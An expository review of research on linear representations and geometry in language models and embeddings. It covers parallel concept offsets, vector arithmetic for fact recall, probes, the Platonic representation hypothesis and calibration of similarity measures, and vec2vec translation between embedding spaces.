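Suppose $\lambda_1$ is a vector $u$ of length 1 and $\lambda_0$ is its opposite. Each training step then changes $\Delta$ only along $u$, whichever word pair $\Delta$ belongs to. If the part along $u$ starts at zero, it reaches $\log(1+2t)$ after training time $t$. Two offsets of length 1 that start perpendicular to each other and to $u$ have a cosine of 0.90 at $t=10$ and 0.98 at $t=1{,}000$. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in general, the cosine goes to 1 when the text vectors are fixed. They prove that the directions for texts and words also come to match when the text vectors are trained too, given an extra condition on the starting point.

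In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between offsets for the same concept was at least 0.97. The concepts depended on one another at random, so the first reason alone couldn't have produced this result. In Llama 2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with the matching word directions than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were far lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower cosines to the complexity of language, and add that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension.

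On this account, imperfect alignment could just mean unfinished training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, find that more training can also make alignment worse. They solve the whole course of learning for a simple network with two yes-or-no concepts. Their example is the shape and colour of an object, but gender and royalty would do as well. With $s$ and $c$ equal to +1 or −1 for the two concepts, the average vector of each of the four classes is

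$$\mu=m+s\,a+c\,b+sc\,d$$

Here $a$ is the contribution of gender and $b$ that of royalty, while $d$ is an interaction, which makes the effect of gender depend on rank. The gender offset is $2(a+d)$ among royal words and $2(a-d)$ among ordinary ones. If $a$ and $d$ are perpendicular, the cosine between the two offsets is

$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert d\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert d\rVert^2}=\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}\qquad\qquad\nu=\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

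An interaction with a tenth of the squared length of $a$ lowers the cosine to 0.82.

Let $\nu_x$ be this ratio in the network's inputs and $\nu_y$ the ratio in the targets it learns to produce. For a linear network with one hidden layer, the cosine at the end of training is

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\,\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\,\nu_y}}$$

With $\nu_x=0.5$ and $\nu_y=0.08$ this comes to 0.67. If either ratio is zero, the offsets end up exactly parallel.

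Alignment can overshoot that value before falling back to it. When the starting weights are small and the concept is stronger than the interaction in inputs and targets combined, the network learns the concept first. The cosine climbs almost to 1, stays there for a while, and then falls as the network learns the interaction. The pattern that distorts the parallelogram in the four-word language was also learned late. The smaller the starting weights, the longer the near-perfect stage lasts, so a training run might well end before the decline begins.

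Depth also affects alignment. If the inputs have an alignment of 0.2 and the targets 0.9, the formula for deep linear networks gives a final alignment of 0.68 with one hidden layer and 0.86 with six. Adding layers moves the final alignment towards that of the targets, so it helps only if the targets are better aligned than the inputs. Yang and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed in next-word prediction, where each target is a single word drawn from many possible ones.

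The exact solutions assume a squared-error loss and an output layer that is always optimal. Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks with a single hidden layer, two kinds of nonlinear function applied to the vectors can't make the offsets more parallel and usually make them less so. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, using 18 translation concepts such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each. When they removed the nonlinear function from the feedforward block just before the point of measurement, the offsets became better aligned for all 18 concepts. Linear probes did at least as well as before on 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point. Gemma has many layers and uses a nonlinear function that the proof doesn't cover, so these results are encouraging but don't confirm the theory.

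### Addition as a way of recalling facts

These results concern how vectors are arranged. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked instead for vector addition in the model's computation. They studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Medium, a feedforward network in a later layer adds a vector that works like an instruction to name the capital. Adding this vector to the one for "Poland" makes the model answer "Warsaw", and adding it to the one for "China" gives "Beijing". They also found similar additions for putting a word in capital letters and for forming the past tense.

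This is better evidence than the standard analogy test because the model itself turns the sum into an answer, so nobody has to search for a nearest neighbour or exclude the query words. But the effect was limited to relations that pair each word with one other word, and it was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) gives a theory for a simplified transformer. If the model can extract a vector for the task from the examples in its prompt, adding that vector to any word vector of the right kind should give the answer.

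Hernandez and colleagues (2023) allowed a more general operation in *Linearity of relation decoding in transformer language models*. They asked whether a matrix and an offset together could take the vector of a subject to that of the object:

$$o\approx M s+b$$

Pure addition is the special case in which $M$ is the identity matrix. As with MuRE in knowledge graphs, the matrix allows several subjects to share one object. A map of this form reproduced the model's answers for some relations. For many others, the model answered correctly but no such map reproduced its answers. Linear decoding is therefore one way a model can store a relation, but evidently not the only one.

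In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) ran the word2vec analogy test on vectors from inside Llama 2 7B. To get a vector for "Athens", they gave the model "She travelled to Athens" and recorded the model's vector at the last token. They checked whether "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" was closest to "Beijing". With the model's unmodified vectors, this worked 47% of the time.

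Feucht and colleagues suspected that the vectors contained too much irrelevant information. A model has to track a word's spelling, grammar and even its rhymes, none of which helps with capital cities. The group's earlier work had identified two kinds of attention head that copy earlier parts of a text, one that copies the meaning of words and one that copies their exact form. Each head has matrices that determine what it copies. They added up these matrices for the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads to get a single matrix $L$. Applying $L$ to every vector before doing the arithmetic raised accuracy to 80%. For capital cities, this matched the model's own accuracy when given five examples in a prompt.

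Using the heads that copy exact form raised accuracy on analogies such as "code" to "coding" and "dance" to "dancing" from around 30% to around 80%. The two versions of the space handled fairly distinct tasks, although plurals of nouns worked in both. Changing a verb from "search" to "searches", for example, worked only in the one for form. Feucht and colleagues could also cut $L$ from 4,096 dimensions to 256 without losing accuracy, so the useful structure occupies a small part of the space.

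Since $L$ is linear, it would have kept the offsets equal if they had started equal, leaving nothing to improve. The gain must mean that the offsets differ mainly in parts of the vectors that $L$ shrinks. This may also explain why, in the 2026 comparison with GloVe, offsets between language models' own vectors predicted people's ratings of analogies so poorly, since no such filter was applied. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) similarly argues that simple vector operations work within certain subspaces that matter for the task.

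The figures aren't comparable with accuracy on the Google set. The program had to pick the answer only from the words in the same task, which is easier than searching a whole vocabulary, but it could also return the query words, and many of its errors on verb forms were query words. Feucht and colleagues also used the best layer for each task, which inflates the scores for every version of the test, and they had no control with shuffled pairs. Offsets failed for opposites, as they must when a relation runs both ways, and for many relations with several words on one side. The experiment tested only offsets, so it doesn't show whether paraphrases are close together in the same subspace.

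### Readable but unused

Much of the evidence for linear representations comes from probes. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes probes that recover places and dates from a model's vectors, and others that separate true statements from false ones across many topics. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, if every later layer ignored one coordinate of a vector, a probe could still read that coordinate perfectly, even though changing it would have no effect on what the model writes.

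Probes can also pick up the wrong concept. Park and colleagues give the example of French texts that happen to be mostly about men. A probe trained on them to detect French would also use gender, whereas a direction computed from pairs of words with the same meaning would not.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that the hypothesis often combines: that the model's vector is a sum with one direction for each feature present, and that a linear probe can recover each feature from the sum. The second is harder to satisfy, since nonlinear methods can recover features in cases where linear ones can't. Even when both claims have to hold, the number of features a model can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, because a space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. A model with 4,096 dimensions could therefore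 give separate directions to many more than 4,096 concepts.

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied the circles on which language models place days and months. These circles also appear in word vectors. Any single direction through a circle of months gives two different months the same value, except at its two ends. A direction that peaks at January can't distinguish February from December. According to Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Engels and colleagues showed that the two-dimensional structure is part of the model's computation and not just detectable by a probe. The circle still lies in a plane, so it fits a broader version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which concepts may occupy subspaces of several dimensions.

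### Linear up to what?

Yao and colleagues go further and argue that the hypothesis has no definite meaning until someone states which changes to the vectors count as mere changes of description. Mathematicians call a set of such changes a group, hence their title. If we allow any invertible linear map, claims about parallel offsets are meaningful but claims about cosines are not. Claims about cosines become meaningful if we allow only rotations and uniform scaling, and claims about lengths if we allow only rotations.

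The problem arises when researchers compare probes with steering vectors by cosine, as they often do. Both are lists of 4,096 numbers in a model like Llama 2, but they change differently when the model's coordinates are rescaled. If a steering vector and a probe are both (1, 1), their cosine is 1. Tripling the first coordinate of every vector in the model turns the steering vector into (3, 1), but the probe must become (⅓, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine between them is then 0.6, although the readings haven't changed.

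The choice isn't entirely free, because some of these changes are built into the architecture. An attention head compares words by taking dot products between "query" vectors and "key" vectors. In ordinary attention, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by a compensating matrix leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Cosines between keys can differ considerably between the two versions, so they can't be a property of what the model computes. The same change doesn't affect the main vectors that pass from layer to layer, so this objection doesn't apply to cosines between those vectors.

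The geometry of a trained model's vectors is arguably a fact about that model, since training produces one particular set of numbers. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that anyone who draws a more general conclusion must show that the geometry is stable across training runs. Their argument doesn't affect most of the experimental results. When adding a vector makes GPT-2 answer "Warsaw", the output changes however we describe the vectors. The argument matters most for claims about angles, including the claim that concepts are nearly perpendicular.

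Parallel offsets between output vectors are less likely to be peculiar to one model. *Beyond the Black Box* reports an "all-or-none" theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in every model with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Real models never have exactly the same probabilities, so researchers have to measure how similar their geometries are.

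## Do different models share one geometry?

One text encoder may represent a sentence with 768 numbers and another with 512. Even when the counts match, the seventeenth number in one model's vector doesn't correspond to the seventeenth in another's, so comparing the vectors directly makes no sense. Researchers instead give both models the same inputs and compare how the resulting vectors relate to one another within each space.

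One option is to compare the whole table of dot products, the Gram matrix. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the average vector from each model's vectors, computes the two Gram matrices $K$ and $L$, and takes the cosine between them as if each were one long list of numbers:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each space and correlates the two rankings. Neighbour overlap ignores distances and asks only which inputs are close. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in space A, the overlap between spaces A and B for $n$ inputs is

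$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Rotating either space changes none of these measures. But they can give very different answers. Suppose that two models place six words along a line:

| | cup | mug | dog | wolf | river | lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| Space B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 4 | 5 |

In both spaces "cup" and "mug" are nearest to each other, as are "dog" and "wolf", and "river" and "lake", so neighbour overlap with $k=1$ is 1, the maximum. But the distance from "cup" to "dog" is 4 in one space and 20 in the other, and CKA is only 0.02. The overlap also depends on $k$. With $k=2$ it is 0.5, and with $k=5$ it is 1 for any two spaces, because each word has only five possible neighbours.

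### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a single representation as they grow and learn from more data, even if one learns from images and another from text. This representation would be a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

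Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured neighbour overlap with $k=10$. Language models that were better at predicting text had a higher overlap with the vision models. But the scores reached only about 0.16, compared with 0.01 by chance. At 0.16, fewer than two of an image's ten nearest neighbours are also neighbours of its caption, on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

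They also give a mathematical argument for convergence, which they describe as one possible account in an idealised world. It has four premises:

1. The world is a sequence of discrete events.
2. Every event has exactly one photo and one caption, and no two events share either.
3. Each model learns to tell observations of events close together in time from observations paired at random, and it reaches the optimum of this task.
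4. Dot products between a model's vectors can reproduce the PMI table exactly, up to a constant.

The third premise describes contrastive learning, whose best scores are PMI plus a term that depends on only one of the two inputs. For two photos $x_a$ and $x_b$ and an encoder $f$,

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\mathrm{PMI}(x_a,x_b)+c(x_a)$$

Swapping the photos changes neither the dot product nor the PMI, so $c$ must be the same for every photo. By the second premise, two photos occur together exactly as often as the events they show, and so do the two captions. If lightning and power cuts occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is 2.08 in photos and captions alike. With $z$ for events, $y$ for captions and $g$ for the caption encoder, this gives

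$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)-c_f=\mathrm{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=g(y_a)\cdot g(y_b)-c_g$$

The two models therefore have the same Gram matrix up to a constant. To illustrate this, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photos, and compared this arrangement with the one in language models. Both roughly matched how people perceive colours.

### Where real models depart from the argument

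The second premise is the least realistic. A red car and a blue car may both have the caption "a car", and a language model has to give identical captions the same vector. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect the amount of information that images and text share to limit how far models can converge, and they found that longer captions increased the overlap.

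More detailed captions solve only part of the problem, however. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, wrote captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos. Agreement between vision and language models improved with longer captions but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that point, their agreement on the ranking of all distances was only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models.

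The fourth premise also fails for words. Real PMI matrices have negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix can't have, and adding a constant to every entry removes at most one of them.

The third premise doesn't cover language models, which learn to predict the next token. The argument also leaves out the encoder's architecture, which matters a lot for inputs that rarely repeat. Even if every premise held, the models would converge on a co-occurrence statistic of the data. *Reality and Practice* argues that the Platonic framing doesn't follow from this convergence.

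### Scores that rise by chance

Larger models can look more alike even if they have nothing in common. In a space with far more dimensions than inputs, random vectors are all nearly perpendicular. Each model's Gram matrix then has large values on its diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, so two unrelated models have a high CKA.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact chance level. If someone shuffles the pairing of $n$ inputs, the average CKA is

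$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}{n-1}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two spaces, roughly the number of directions in which the vectors vary substantially. For 1,024 inputs and an effective dimension of 100 in both spaces, chance gives 0.10. At an effective dimension of 400 it gives 0.39. The chance level for neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the dimensions.

Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score that arises by chance tends to be higher.

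Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects. They shuffle the captions many times, recompute the highest score each time, and find a threshold $\tau$ that only a small share of shuffled scores exceed, such as 5%. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big)$$

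They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 images and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only very close inputs showed no agreement after calibration, so the models matched on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on neighbourhoods.

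Shi and colleagues reply that calibration can remove or reverse a trend. The pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold for the highest score, even if another pair produced that score. For example, if a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.05, and a larger one scores 0.35 with a threshold of 0.20, the calibrated scores are 0.26 and 0.19, so the larger model now seems to agree less. If the larger model's best pair of layers had a threshold of only 0.05, calibrating that pair alone would have given 0.32.

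In the first generation of Meta's LLaMA models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose a middle or final layer in advance, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four model families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. But when they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the highest score, the LLaMA trend still reversed, contrary to their prediction, so the single threshold can't fully explain the reversal. Two of the four families have only three models each, too few to establish a trend.

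The trend in neighbour overlap is also less secure than it looks. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values in the vectors before scaling them to length 1. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping for one model family, BLOOMZ, the trends with model size at a middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

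Ten neighbours are about 1% of a set of 1,024 inputs, so they need not be close matches. A photo of a sports car may have a truck and a bus among its ten nearest neighbours because the set contains few other cars. Koepke and colleagues added up to 15 million other images and captions to choose neighbours from. With $k=10$, overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 inputs. That is still thousands of times the chance level, but two models of the same kind of data kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets. When $k$ was always 1% of the inputs, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the set grew.

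Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer to the input. In their own tests, doubling the number of images multiplied the overlap by about 0.67 for vision–language pairs and 0.86 for pairs of vision models. For language models that differed only in their random starting weights, the factor was about 0.99. These findings are compatible because the overlap in a larger set depends on finer distinctions, and it falls only if the models differ on them.

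Using ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues reduced each model's vectors to their strongest patterns and measured how well models agreed on the ranking of distances. Agreement between vision and language models was highest, at 0.75, with only three patterns, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models of the same kind of data agree on the weaker patterns, so those patterns aren't just noise.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the two measures Gröger and colleagues compared differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate these differences, You, Jang and colleagues introduce a global measure that ignores distances. For each model they find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, and count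 the links that two models' trees share. They report that this overlap also remains after calibration and generally rises with model capability.

In the six-word example, each tree has five links, and the two trees share three: "cup" to "mug", "dog" to "wolf" and "river" to "lake". The overlap is 0.6, even though the wider arrangements are quite different. All three shared links join nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour if no two distances are equal. In real vision–language pairs, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. The remaining links matched more often than chance predicts, but it is unclear from the evidence whether they match more often in larger models. Tree overlap is therefore weak evidence of global convergence.

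You and colleagues also tested distances by giving each shared link a weight of

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its lengths in the two spaces, after putting the spaces on a common scale, and $\tau$ now sets how strict the test is. Agreement weakened and its trend flattened as the test became stricter. Some of this is unavoidable. At their strictest setting, $\tau=0.0001$, a link whose lengths differ by 0.1% gets a weight of only 0.00005, and even two training runs of the same model would probably fail such a test.

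The existing vision and language models that Shi and colleagues tested differ mostly in which pairs of items are closer. If one model only stretched large distances more than another, both would rank the pairs in the same order, and a rising curve could map one set of squared distances onto the other. But fitting any rising curve instead of a straight line explained only another 0.04% to 0.12% of the discrepancy. Shi and colleagues also prove that two contrastive losses lead to the same ranking in an idealised model, but when they trained image networks with these losses, all 64 pairs of networks differed even in which items were neighbours.

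### Shared attributes as the cause

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why coarse agreement might coexist with fine disagreement. They assume that every input has a few attributes from a long list, and that these are the same for all models. Each model gives every attribute a direction, nearly perpendicular to the others, and represents an input as a weighted sum of the directions for its attributes, plus noise. The dot product of two inputs then depends mainly on the attributes they share:

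$$v_1\cdot v_2\approx\sum_{\text{shared attributes }i}m_{1i}\,m_{2i}$$

The weights $m$ differ between models. Suppose that every input has ten attributes and each product of weights lies between 0.05 and 0.125. Two inputs that share eight attributes have a dot product between 0.4 and 1, and two that share one have at most 0.125, so the first pair is closer in every model. But a pair that shares five attributes can have a dot product from 0.25 to 0.625, so it may be closer than the pair that shares eight in one model and farther apart in another.

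To test the theory, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Models typically agreed more on these sparse descriptions than on the original vectors. A sparse autoencoder also discards weak components, so removing noise may explain some of the higher agreement. The theory also predicts more noise for rare inputs, and language models and text encoders did agree less on rare words than on common ones.

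### Translation without paired examples

If two text encoders arrange texts in the same way, it should be possible to match their spaces without knowing which vectors belong to the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, do this with a method called vec2vec. They take a million vectors from each encoder, computed from different texts, and train networks that translate between the two spaces through a shared one. Training has three main goals:

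- Another network shouldn't be able to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- Translating a vector there and back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between vectors.

For one pair of encoders, dropping either of the last two goals reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

To score a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors (800 for tweets) belonged to the same text. Some encoders share a backbone, the pretrained network that they were built from. The ranges cover different pairs of encoders:

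| Texts and encoders | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, same backbone | 99–100% |
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, different backbones | 82–100% |
| Tweets, different backbones | 53–100% |
| Medical records, different backbones | 1–60% |
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, to or from CLIP | 0–72% |

In the first row, the untranslated vectors already matched 99–100% of the time, so translation could add almost nothing. The second row is the stronger result, because untranslated vectors from different backbones matched 0% of the time. All the translators were trained on questions and Wikipedia answers, and they did worse on medical records, so what they learned doesn't carry over fully to other subjects. The CLIP test used CLIP's vectors for texts, so it doesn't show translation between text and images. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues report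 the best of several runs.

The method can use only the shape of each cloud of vectors, so the shapes must be similar and irregular enough to fit together in only one way. For example, twelve months evenly spaced on a circle fit onto themselves in 24 ways, so the shape alone can't be used to tell January from July. But the translators are networks that can bend the space, so their success doesn't prove that distances are equal across models. The hypothesis that Jha and colleagues set out to support covers only models with the same training objective and the same kind of data.

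Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) extends the approach with linear maps. A successful linear map is stronger evidence of shared geometry, because linear maps preserve sums and equal offsets. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Gupta and colleagues in which a distance-preserving map, such as a rotation, connects independently trained models of images and text. They also cite work that matches images to words without paired examples, but say it relies on small sets of about 100 categories and doesn't scale to realistic data.

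These results matter for privacy because someone who steals a database of vectors, without the texts or the encoder, can translate the vectors into a known space and recover part of what the texts said. In a test on 50 company emails, a language model judged that the recovered text revealed information about up to 80% of them, depending on the pair of encoders.

### Agreement and correctness

Two models can share a geometry that misrepresents meaning. For example, separately trained word-vector models are all likely to place "hot" near "cold", even though the words are opposites. Models trained on the same web pages will also share whatever errors and stereotypes those pages contain.

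Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a more general objection, based on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. If a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light, we can't tell from correlation alone whether it represents "a dog" or "a dog or a dimly lit horse". If it represents the second, it isn't mistaken when it occurs in response to the horse. Measures such as CKA compare patterns of similarity, so they can't show what a model's vectors represent or when they misrepresent it. Landau and Keren suggest studying what the vectors do when a model performs a particular task. That means changing the vectors and observing the output, as Merullo and colleagues did with GPT-2.
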